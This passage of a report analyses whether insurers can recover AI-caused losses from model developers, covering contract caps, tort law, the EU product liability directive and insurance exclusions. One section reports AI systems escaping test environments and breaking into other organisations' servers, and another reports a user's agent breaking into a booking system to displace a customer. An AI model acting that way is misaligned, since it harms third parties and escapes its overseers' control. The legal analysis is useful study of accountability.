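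The dispute was over how much the insurers had to allege about each customer. In April 2025 a Delaware judge dismissed the case, relying partly on earlier decisions against healthcare organisations that had tried to recover costs from tobacco companies. Those decisions required a payer to identify each person harmed. Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed in February 2026. Law360 explains that the tobacco cases involved loosely defined groups of people with individual injuries. Blackbaud's customers, however, were a known group with identical contracts and complaints about a single event. The insurers had also listed each customer and described similar expenses.

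The insurers haven't yet won any money. They still have to prove that Blackbaud broke its contracts and that this caused the expenses. As the case proceeds, Blackbaud can ask for details of each customer's costs, and responding may use up some of the savings from pooling.

The ruling would help insurers most where an AI developer had made the same specific promise to many customers and broken it in the same way. It would do little for a customer whose contract contained no promise about the model's behaviour.

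Regulators acted much faster than the insurers. Between March 2023 and June 2024, Blackbaud agreed to pay about $59 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the attorneys general of all 50 states and Washington, D.C. Travelers and Philadelphia Indemnity together paid less than 4% of that amount. The states' settlements required Blackbaud to improve its security, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete data it no longer needed. Because these orders came well before the insurers' case got past its first legal challenge, regulators almost certainly deserve more of the credit for any improvement.

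### CrowdStrike

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security software company CrowdStrike caused far more damage than the Blackbaud breach, but there is no sign of a comparable lawsuit by insurers. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies $5.4 billion.

Insurers couldn't recover most of that loss because they never paid for it. An ordinary business interruption policy typically wouldn't cover the outage, according to Claims Journal's *Insurers Face Business Interruption Claims After Global Tech Outage* (2024). Cyber policies were more useful, but some covered only malicious attacks, and many didn't start paying until a business had been offline for several hours. Parametrix, which estimated the loss at $5.4 billion, expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of it.

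Disputes over coverage can also delay recovery. In July 2026, two years after the CrowdStrike outage, an airline and one of its insurers sued each other over whether the policy covered 1,600 cancelled flights, as Mealey's reported in *Insurer, Airline File Dueling Coverage Complaints Over CrowdStrike Outage* (2026).

The next obstacle was CrowdStrike's contracts. Delta Air Lines said the outage cost it $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of that amount. If other customers' caps were equally low relative to their losses, and insurance covered 20% of losses, CrowdStrike would bear less than 0.4% of the total through recovery claims, even if insurers pursued every claim and won.

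Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024 and alleged gross negligence, because courts often won't enforce a cap against a company that was grossly negligent. Delta alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike argued that Delta was trying to turn a contract dispute into a negligence claim, which the economic loss rule generally prevents. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case proceed. It was still under way in 2026, but judges had dismissed separate lawsuits by passengers and investors. If Delta wins, insurers that paid other customers will have a clearer way to avoid the cap, though they may have waited too long to sue.

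Insurers would also find it harder to pool claims against CrowdStrike than those against Blackbaud. CrowdStrike sent every customer the same update, but Delta's disruption lasted more than five days and United's only three, according to CLM, a trade body for claims and litigation professionals. CrowdStrike could argue that a customer was partly to blame for its own slow recovery. That argument could differ for each company, so each insurer would need evidence about its policyholder's computer systems.

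CrowdStrike improved its product anyway. Within three weeks it had publicly explained the fault and announced more testing, staged releases and more control for customers over when updates reach their machines. No court had ordered these changes, and Delta hadn't yet sued. The company was probably most worried about losing customers, who had all just seen what a bad update could do.

### What the successful claims had in common

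PG&E and the tobacco companies paid large sums to insurers and other payers. Insurers' lawsuits against Hyundai, Kia and Blackbaud have survived attempts to dismiss them. In all of these cases, payers combined many similar claims against one company or a small group, and others had already uncovered much of the evidence.

| Case | Source of the harm | Public evidence | Result for payers |
|---|---|---|---|
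| PG&E | One utility's equipment | State fire investigations | $11 billion |
| Tobacco | Similar products from a few companies | Medical studies and leaked company documents | About $246 billion promised to states |
| Hyundai and Kia | One missing device | Theft videos, and immobilisers on Canadian models | Undecided |
| Blackbaud | One breach | Regulators' investigations | Undecided |
| Amazon | Many unrelated products | Often little beyond the insurer's own inquiry | Courts split |
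| CrowdStrike | One faulty update | The company's own report | No known large recovery |

The CrowdStrike outage involved one defendant, one defect, thousands of affected customers and excellent public evidence, but these features are not enough for subrogation to succeed. Insurers must also have paid much of the loss, and the contract must not cap liability so low that they have little to collect. PG&E's insurers faced no such caps, and strict liability let them avoid most of the argument over fault.

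Public evidence of a single defect helps payers recover money, but it also attracts regulators, journalists and other plaintiffs, who often get results sooner. This makes it hard to tell whether the recovery itself changed anything. Recovery claims might add more deterrence where the harm is too scattered or ordinary to attract this attention, but an insurer would have to find the pattern and prove it alone. None of these cases shows an insurer doing that successfully on a large scale.

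Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often recovery succeeds. Reporters cover billion-dollar lawsuits, while an insurer that decides not to pursue a $50,000 claim leaves no public record. Confidential settlements hide some successes too, which biases the record in the other direction. A better study would start with a list of serious product failures, including ones that never made the news, and measure how often the insurers that paid for the damage recovered anything from the manufacturer.

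## The legal claim an insurer would have against a model developer

An insurer that pays for damage done by an AI model usually has a much weaker claim against the developer than insurers had against PG&E. If its policyholder bought access to the model, the developer's standard contract limits the claim to a year's fees. If the policyholder had no contract with the developer, the insurer has to rely on tort law, which in the United States rarely covers purely financial losses. New European rules make product defects easier to prove, but they don't cover business losses.

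### The developers' contracts

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit the company's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude damages for lost profits, revenue or data. Both limits apply to contract claims and to tort claims, including negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI and Google (2026) use the same 12-month cap in their business terms. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small one generally has to accept the standard contract.

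| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Fraud, indemnities, infringement of intellectual property |
| Third-party claims the developer covers | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
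| Third-party claims the customer covers | Those over its inputs or data, or over prohibited uses | Those over its application or content, or over prohibited uses | Those over its application or data, or over prohibited uses |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration | Mostly California courts |

The OpenAI column comes from the company's May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, which tracks changes to the contract, shows that the version dated January 2026 still had the cap and the arbitration clause.

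OpenAI's cap has an exception for gross negligence, but an insurer would have to prove an extreme lack of care, which is much harder than proving an ordinary mistake. Anthropic and Google have no such exception, although their limits apply only as far as the law allows. California law governs most of their American contracts, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury. An insurer couldn't use that rule if a model deleted data by accident.

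Developers also promise very little in their contracts about how the model will behave. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and doesn't promise that outputs will be accurate. OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation, but it accepts no liability for beta services. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make customers responsible for supervising its agents and for what the agents do on their behalf. An insurer could still bring a contract claim if a developer broke a specific promise, as the insurers in the Blackbaud case allege Blackbaud did, but it would have trouble finding such a promise in these contracts.

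Anthropic and Google also forbid customers from assigning their contract rights without permission. This may not block ordinary subrogation, because the insurer's right usually arises automatically when it pays the customer. The clause would be a bigger problem for Reinker and Rosenberg's proposal, in which customers sign over their entire claims to an insurer in advance.

### How the cap affects a $400,000 loss

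In the purchasing-agent example, the customer never dealt with the developer. Suppose the integrator paid the developer $600,000 in fees over the previous year. The procurement firm bought the finished agent from the integrator. Three insurers might try to recover money from the developer, and each faces a different obstacle.

| Insurer | Does the developer's cap apply? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
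| The customer's cyber insurer | No | The economic loss rule |
| The procurement firm's liability insurer | Probably not | The developer must itself be liable to the customer |
| The integrator's liability insurer | Yes | The cap and the exclusion of lost profits |

The cap doesn't bind the customer's insurer or a bystander's insurer, because a contract normally can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. A developer can try to bind customers by requiring integrators to pass its limits on to them, as Barracuda required Fusion to do, but nobody can pass a contract term on to a bystander.

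The procurement firm's insurer would seek contribution from the developer. It can generally recover only if the developer and the firm were both liable for the customer's loss. If the economic loss rule protects the developer from liability to the customer, the insurer generally has no contribution claim, even though the firm may owe the customer money for breaking their contract.

The integrator's insurer is better off in one respect, because the $600,000 cap is more than the whole loss. But most of the loss came from interrupted business. If the insurer pays $300,000 towards the loss, and only $60,000 of that is for restoring the deleted records, the developer will argue that the exclusion of lost profits removes the other $240,000. The insurer could reply that a contribution claim enforces what the developer owes the customer and doesn't depend on the contract, but Anthropic's limits apply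 regardless of the form of the claim. That would leave the insurer with a $60,000 claim, which isn't worth pursuing if the case costs $200,000.

Pooling claims doesn't help much either, because the cap applies to all of the integrator's claims combined. If the same fault costs 100 of the integrator's customers $350,000 each, the total is $35 million and the developer owes at most $600,000, or 1.7%. The cap therefore reduces recovery most for the large groups of similar claims that would otherwise be worth bringing.

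#### Developers can send the bill back

Even if a bystander's insurer avoids the liability cap and wins, the developer may not bear the loss, because the integrator may have to reimburse it. Suppose the insurer recovers $350,000 from OpenAI over an agent that an integrator built. OpenAI's terms require the integrator to cover third-party claims related to its application, including legal fees, and the cap doesn't apply to this obligation. The integrator could therefore owe OpenAI the full $350,000, while the cap limits most of what OpenAI could owe the integrator to a year's service fees.

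Google has a similar clause. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud terms* reports that Google extended it in October 2026 to cover breaches involving AI agents. Anthropic's clause is narrower, and might not apply if the model failed even though the customer used it properly.

Some of the cost would probably stay with the developer. California courts are often reluctant to make one company pay for another's active negligence unless their contract clearly requires it, and a small integrator may not have the money. But a developer with a strong indemnity faces less risk from recovery claims than the size of the judgments suggests. The dockworkers' employers Bernstein described had to pay under a similar arrangement.

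Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that contracts are the best way for companies that deal with each other to divide foreseeable risks. For example, a developer could offer generous protection to a florist and less to a hospital. This might work well if customers could judge the risk and bargain over it. Under current standard terms, however, the florist and the hospital get the same cap, and neither can bargain on behalf of a bystander.

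### Claims under American tort law

An insurer with no contract claim can try product liability or negligence. Product liability requires a product, and courts have traditionally counted only physical things as products. Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* explains that courts also used to dismiss most lawsuits over harmful algorithms at an early stage. Some judges held that algorithms weren't products, while others relied on free speech or on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

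Courts now allow more of these cases to proceed. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* called the decision a "complete game-changer". The judge also allowed a claim against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the chatbot. An insurer would bring a similar claim against a developer whose model an integrator had used.

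The ruling is of limited use to insurers. It came before trial, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before an appeals court could review it. It also concerned a finished app for the public, whereas a developer that gives businesses access to a model on its own servers can argue that it sells a service rather than a product.

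Even if a model is a product, the developer won't necessarily be liable without fault. Hyperdimensional notes that since 1998 the test for product designs in the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law has been to weigh their risks against their usefulness, which is much like asking whether the maker was negligent. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that under current law, courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable. Without strict liability, an insurer would have to show that the developer was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model. This is difficult while nobody agrees on what careful developers do. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

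#### Financial losses

The economic loss rule is probably the biggest obstacle for cyber insurers. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied this principle to businesses that had lost income when their customers moved away because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The businesses couldn't recover their losses in negligence because the leak hadn't damaged their property.

An AI agent that orders the wrong goods or takes a website offline causes the same kind of loss. Deleted data is a harder case, because courts disagree about whether data counts as property. If the records in the $400,000 example are property, the insurer may be able to recover the cost of restoring them and the income the customer lost as a result. If they aren't, the claim against the developer may be worth nothing, however careless the developer was.

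In the United States, insurers that pay for injuries and damaged buildings have the strongest tort claims against model developers. Cyber insurers are more likely to pay when an AI agent goes wrong inside a business, but their tort claims are among the weakest.

Insurers are using consumer protection laws against Hyundai and Kia, and states can use these laws to seek penalties without proving each person's loss. In October 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection law, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026). Meta plans to appeal. A penalty that large would certainly get an AI developer's attention, but the money goes to the state, and none goes to the insurers that paid the victims.

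### Proving what caused the loss

Axios describes a case in Australia in which a man's AI agent allegedly broke into a booking system and removed another customer to get him a place in a full fitness class. The man chose the goal, but he hadn't asked the agent to break into anything. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security said it remains unsettled whether AI companies have to secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

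Courts can find that a loss had more than one cause. They generally ask whether the loss would have happened without the developer's mistake, and then ask the same question about the deployer's. If both answers are no, the court divides the fault between them.

AI has one advantage over medicines here, because an expert can run the accident again. Suppose an insurer's expert recreates the failed order in a safe copy of the customer's system and runs it 1,000 times. The following results are invented:

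| Test | Runs in which the agent deleted the records |
|---|---|
| Original model and credentials | 30 |
| Same model with a safeguard the developer could have added | 3 |
| Original model with credentials that couldn't delete records | 0 |

The safeguard would have prevented 90% of the deletions, so it would more likely than not have prevented this one. If it had cut the number only from 30 to 18, it would have prevented 40%, and the insurer would face the same problem as the Vioxx patients. The third test shows that the procurement firm's choice of credentials was also a cause. It doesn't determine how much blame each company deserves, which depends on how easily each could have prevented the loss and what each could reasonably expect of the other.

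The test is convincing only if the expert can use the same version of the model, with the same settings and instructions. If the developer has retired that version, the insurer may need a court order to access it. Anthropic and OpenAI also forbid customers from reverse engineering their services, which could restrict more detailed investigations.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts needn't always open the "black box". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A court might do the same if an agent ignores a clear instruction not to delete anything. But courts have traditionally been more willing to infer negligence when the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, and a deployer controls much of what an agent can do.

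#### Who holds the evidence

The insurer needs records from several companies:

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, commands and the agent's actions | What did the damage, and whether the agent broke its instructions | Integrator or deployer |
| Permissions and backup settings | Whether the deployer was careful | Deployer or hosting company |
| Model version and settings | Whether the same failure happens again | Developer, with some details in the integrator's records |
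| Tests before release | Whether the developer knew about the fault | Developer |
| Reports from other customers | Whether the fault was common, and when the developer learned of it | Developer |

A deployer's insurer can get the deployer's logs from its own policyholder, but the customer's insurer has to ask the deployer, which it may be about to sue. Both insurers need the developer's internal tests to prove negligence, and neither can easily get them.

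Some of the evidence may also disappear quickly. OpenAI deletes a business customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing. A customer that cancels its contract after a loss could therefore cause the deletion of evidence its insurer needs. Google may log prompts when its safety tools detect possible abuse, but an insurer can't rely on those logs to capture an ordinary mistake.

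Arbitration makes the insurer's claim harder to prove. Arbitrators usually let the parties demand fewer documents than a court would, and the results are generally private, so one insurer can't build on what another discovered. Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. Insurers with identical claims might each have to prove the same fault separately, which is expensive and removes much of the benefit of dealing with only a few developers.

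### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) solves several of these problems for consumers. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Models on sale before then stay under the old rules, but developers replace models so often that the old rules should matter less within a year or two.

The Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and expressly counts software as a product. Its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. The Directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

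Suppose an AI assistant that controls a family's heating switches it off during a frost. The pipes burst, and the home insurer pays €30,000. The insurer can take over the family's claim, because the Directive explicitly allows claims by subrogated parties. It could sue the company that made the assistant. It could also sue the developer of the model inside it, since the maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the whole product defective. If the developer is based outside the EU, the insurer can instead pursue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. This reduces the difficulty with foreign manufacturers that Goudkamp raised about self-driving cars.

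The insurer still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but it gets help with both:

- **Disclosure.** Once the insurer has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
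- **Obvious malfunctions.** The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. Turning off the heating in a frost might qualify.
- **Technical complexity.** If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, the insurer needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. A component maker can also escape liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions, so a developer will often blame the assistant's maker. An integrator that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control may itself count as a manufacturer. The existence of a newer, safer version of the model does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

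Carelessness by another company doesn't reduce what the developer owes the victim, though the victim's own carelessness can. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise after the sale from software under their control, including from a missing safety update. This removes a problem that Pütz and colleagues identified in the German law on self-driving cars. The €500 threshold and the optional cap on total injury claims no longer apply.

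#### Business losses and claims between companies

The Directive compensates only natural persons (people, not companies). They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used professionally. If the customer in the $400,000 example were a European company, its insurer could recover nothing under these rules. An insurer that paid for a worker's injury could still claim under them.

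A developer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, but it may be able to limit its liability to another company. If the home insurer sues the assistant's maker and the maker pays the €30,000, the Directive leaves the maker's claim against the model's developer to national law. The Directive's only provision on contractual waivers lets a manufacturer give up its right of recovery against small software suppliers, and the leading AI developers are far too big to qualify. A cap like Anthropic's could therefore limit what the assistant's maker recovers, unless national law overrides it.

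How much the developer pays depends on whom the first insurer sues. If it sues the developer, the cap doesn't apply and the developer owes the full €30,000, though it may have a claim against the assistant's maker. If it sues the assistant's maker, the developer may pay only a fraction of that. The insurer gets its €30,000 either way, so it will probably choose whichever company is easier to sue.

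#### National laws and the directive that failed

An insurer can't enforce the Directive itself against a private company. Each EU country has to write the rules into its own law by 9 December 2026. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by mid-August 2026. Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published bills.

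These laws will differ in whether they let a manufacturer avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Most of the countries Freeman and colleagues compare allow this defence, but Finland's bill doesn't. The difference matters to insurers because developers, who can't fully predict how a new model will behave, might often use the defence.

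The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue AI developers, providers and users for careless mistakes. It would have covered businesses as well as consumers, so it might have helped their insurers obtain evidence and prove causation. The European Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms* lists the withdrawal among several decisions by lawmakers to shield AI companies from liability. For business losses, European insurers still depend on contracts and each country's ordinary law.

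### When a developer's own agent causes the damage

Several incidents in 2026 involved no deployer separate from the model developer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had left a test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had entered three other organisations' systems during testing. Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents, according to *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

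The developer built the model, chose the task and ran the test, so it can't blame a customer's instructions or permissions. It also has nearly all the evidence. No contract caps its liability unless the victim is also its customer, and even then the break-in may have nothing to do with the contract. If an insurer can't recover in a case like this, it is unlikely to recover when a deployer is involved.

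Product liability doesn't fit well, however, because the developer wasn't selling the model it was testing. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

Negligence is more promising. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that the questions will be what the companies knew, how well they understood what could happen and what guardrails they had. He hesitantly compared the companies to a tiger owner who didn't lock the cage, although tiger owners generally have to pay for injuries even if they did lock it. An insurer could try to show that the test environment was poorly sealed without having to explain why the model behaved as it did. But if the victim's only loss was the cost of investigating the break-in, the economic loss rule could still defeat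 the claim.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act offers a way around that rule, since it lets hacking victims sue for the cost of responding to an attack and for income lost while their service was down. But the victim must show that the defendant gained access intentionally, and courts haven't settled whether a model's actions can establish its developer's intent. Tucker reports that some legal experts see intent as a serious obstacle to criminal charges too. The Act also bars civil claims for negligent software design, so proving that the developer trained the model badly wouldn't be enough.

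There is no public sign that any victim's insurer has brought a recovery claim over these incidents. The reported damage was small, and a developer that has just admitted to breaking into another company has good reasons to pay quickly and quietly. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. Those documents could help a later claimant, as state investigations helped the insurers in the PG&E case.

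### The administration's turn to existing law

The incidents also changed the politics of liability in Washington. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new AI rules. Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October his new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and take "swift, decisive action to remedy any and all harm", according to Eastland. It threatened unspecified consequences.

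None of this gives an insurer a new claim. Victims can't enforce the task force's demand that developers repair the harm, and legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak even for the federal government to use. A developer's public disclosures would, however, give insurers evidence they couldn't easily get themselves.

Negligence and product liability in the United States are mostly state law, and state legislatures are the most likely source of better claims for insurers. Claims Journal reports that state lawmakers had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026 by late October and adopted 280, though many concerned matters such as deepfakes. But a December 2025 executive order called for challenges to state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to bring them. A state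 law that gave insurers a right to recover from AI developers could be challenged too, though the order doesn't stop judges from applying ordinary negligence law to AI.

Several members of Congress want to go beyond existing law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal would make AI platforms responsible for known or predictable harm to their users, according to *Meet the New AI Boss, Worse Than the Old Internet Boss*, a post on The Trichordist, a blog that supports the proposal. A duty owed only to users wouldn't help a bystander's insurer. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. Those changes would address two of the main obstacles to recovery. But any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.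 The AI LEAD Act's sponsors were also mainly concerned about chatbots that harm children, so the act might do more for a family's health insurer than for a company's cyber insurer.

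## How insurers are treating AI risk

A stronger legal claim against model developers helps an insurer only if it has paid for the loss. In late 2026, most insurance for AI losses comes from ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. Many insurers have won permission to exclude AI losses from those policies, while a few specialist insurers sell cover designed for AI. These choices determine how much of the harm insurance covers (c in the cost-share formula) and which kinds of loss can lead to a recovery claim.

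### Cover in policies that don't mention AI

People in the insurance industry call coverage of AI "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes it. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent, according to Trout and colleagues. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses that had occurred.

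Silent cover, where a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes AI, suits the proposal well because an insurer that pays under an ordinary policy gets its usual subrogation rights. But nobody can be sure it will pay until someone makes a claim. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), written by Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how such cover can fail. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Some cyber policies may also not cover what a rogue AI agent does, because they define a "user" as an employee or contractor.

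### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, which cover what a business owes for injuring people or damaging their property. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. This exclusion defines generative AI as any machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Of the other two, one applies only to personal and advertising injury and the other to cover on products and completed work (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

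CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, mostly ones written by ISO, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests. LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, says insurers have won approvals in all 50 states. W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion that applies even if the use of AI is only "alleged", so a business could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint.

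Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Jergler reports that Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, thinks the rise in filings probably means insurers will start using the exclusions soon. ISO's parent company confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure her. ISO's exclusion doesn't affect her health insurance, so her health insurer still pays and can look for someone to sue. But the shop's liability insurer no longer pays, so it has no contribution claim against the model developer. If the shop can't afford the damages, the health insurer has more reason to pursue the developer. The exclusions could therefore lead to a few claims against developers, though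 health insurers have recovered very little in the past.

CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that crosses 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates how far insurers have withdrawn. Patent infringement, for example, needs a specialist policy whether or not AI is involved, so most of its row would be marked "excluded" anyway. According to the same table, general liability and product liability policies still cover injuries and physical damage from AI defects.

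### Policies written for AI

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 14 products and endorsements that expressly cover AI losses. The sellers include Munich Re, its subsidiary HSB, Armilla, AIUC, Testudo, Coalition and Vouch. Leung and colleagues relied on public descriptions because insurers seldom publish full policy wordings, and they warn that a policy may cover less than its marketing implies.

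Some of these policies cover liability. Testudo's policy, which launched in January 2026, pays when someone sues a business over its use of generative AI. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover for hallucinations, poor performance and regulatory violations, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. AIUC offers up to $50 million, but the customer's AI agent must meet AIUC's own safety standard and pass quarterly tests. One of AIUC's founders was an early Anthropic employee, according to Fortune (2025).

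Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays if an AI system misses a target accuracy or error rate agreed between the insurer and the customer. AXA XL's endorsement to its cyber policy covers risks such as data poisoning, but only for companies developing or deploying their own generative models, not for those using a service such as ChatGPT.

Testudo's policy fits the subrogation proposal best, because a deployer that loses a lawsuit may share liability with the model developer. A performance policy fits badly because a model can miss an accuracy target without anyone having broken a promise or been careless, so the insurer may have no one to recover its payment from. With AXA XL's endorsement, the policyholder often built the model itself, and an insurer can't claim against its own customer.

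#### Keeping the right to recover

It isn't publicly known whether any of these insurers waive their recovery rights against model developers. Without a waiver, they would normally keep those rights, but the policyholder may already have accepted a contract that makes the claim nearly worthless. In their paper on AI insurance claims, Leung and colleagues expect insurers eventually to charge more or decline cover when a customer's AI vendor disclaims liability or refuses to produce evidence. That would give customers a reason to ask for better terms, but they may not get them, since CSIS says even large companies routinely accept terms from model developers that they would refuse from other suppliers.

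Insurers may also want to stay on good terms with developers. Trout and colleagues recommend partnerships in which developers tell insurers which model version a customer uses, how its agents behave and how often safety filters block its requests. An insurer that relied on OpenAI or Anthropic for this information would risk losing it by suing them, and a developer could ask the insurer to waive its subrogation rights in exchange for the information.

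The same report recommends that insurers exclude losses from failures of the upstream model, including hallucinations, outages and defects. This would prevent recovery claims against the developer, because insurers would pay only when the deployer or integrator was at fault, which is when the developer is least likely to owe anything.

This exclusion would also give the insurer a reason to use evidence against the model to deny the customer's claim instead of pursuing the developer. Suppose the cyber insurer in the $400,000 example can show that the model was to blame. Without the exclusion, it pays the customer $350,000 and, at the illustrative odds used earlier, can expect to recover $35,000 from the developer before legal costs. With the exclusion, it can refuse to pay and save the whole $350,000, leaving the customer with the loss.

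### Whether AI cover will grow

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already cover much of it, and Abraham and Sharkey expect express AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. They put cyber insurance at $16.6 billion in the United States alone. Trout and colleagues give roughly $16 billion for the whole world, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, but cyber insurance is a large business either way.

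CSIS is much more worried. It says insurers are "regulating by withdrawal", meaning that they refuse to cover AI instead of telling businesses how to use it safely and setting premiums to match. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS doubts there is time for AI insurance to develop that slowly. It wants a national incident database, a working group of regulators to review the exclusions, a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, and licensed organisations that verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification proposal, sponsored the research. CSIS answers Abraham and Sharkey by arguing that the market they expect would arrive years sooner with better information.

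Even Abraham and Sharkey's prediction is less encouraging for subrogation than it sounds. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers only 1% to 10% of cyber losses. Businesses with cyber insurance recover 28% of their losses in the average breach. The optimistic developer cost share of 30% assumed that insurance covered 87.5% of the harm. At 10% coverage, the developer's share would be 3.4%. At 1%, it would be about 0.3%, and the developer in the cheap-safety example would spend nothing extra on safety. Health and home insurance should raise average coverage for physical harm, but much of the damage from AI agents so far has been to data and business operations.

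### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Insurers could reduce AI losses without suing anyone, by requiring precautions or charging careless customers more. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think cyber insurance shows that this approach can fail badly. Companies didn't have to report most incidents, so insurers lacked data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Insurers failed to anticipate the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

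Cyber insurers assessed customers mainly through questionnaires, which often missed whether a company had set up its defences properly. An insurer that asked tougher questions risked losing business to one that didn't. Premiums mostly depended on a company's revenue and industry, so companies with better security got little discount. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder for insurers than cybersecurity, because its risks are more varied and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. They make an exception for visible, frequent events such as crashes by self-driving cars.

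A worrying finding for recovery claims is that the lawyers insurers provide after a cyberattack may discourage investigators from recording what went wrong, in case the victim's customers sue. This limits the policyholder's liability but doesn't improve its safety. With AI, it would also keep evidence against the model developer from being recorded. A report that proves the model failed may also show that the deployer ignored warnings, so the deployer's liability insurer might prefer that nobody write it.

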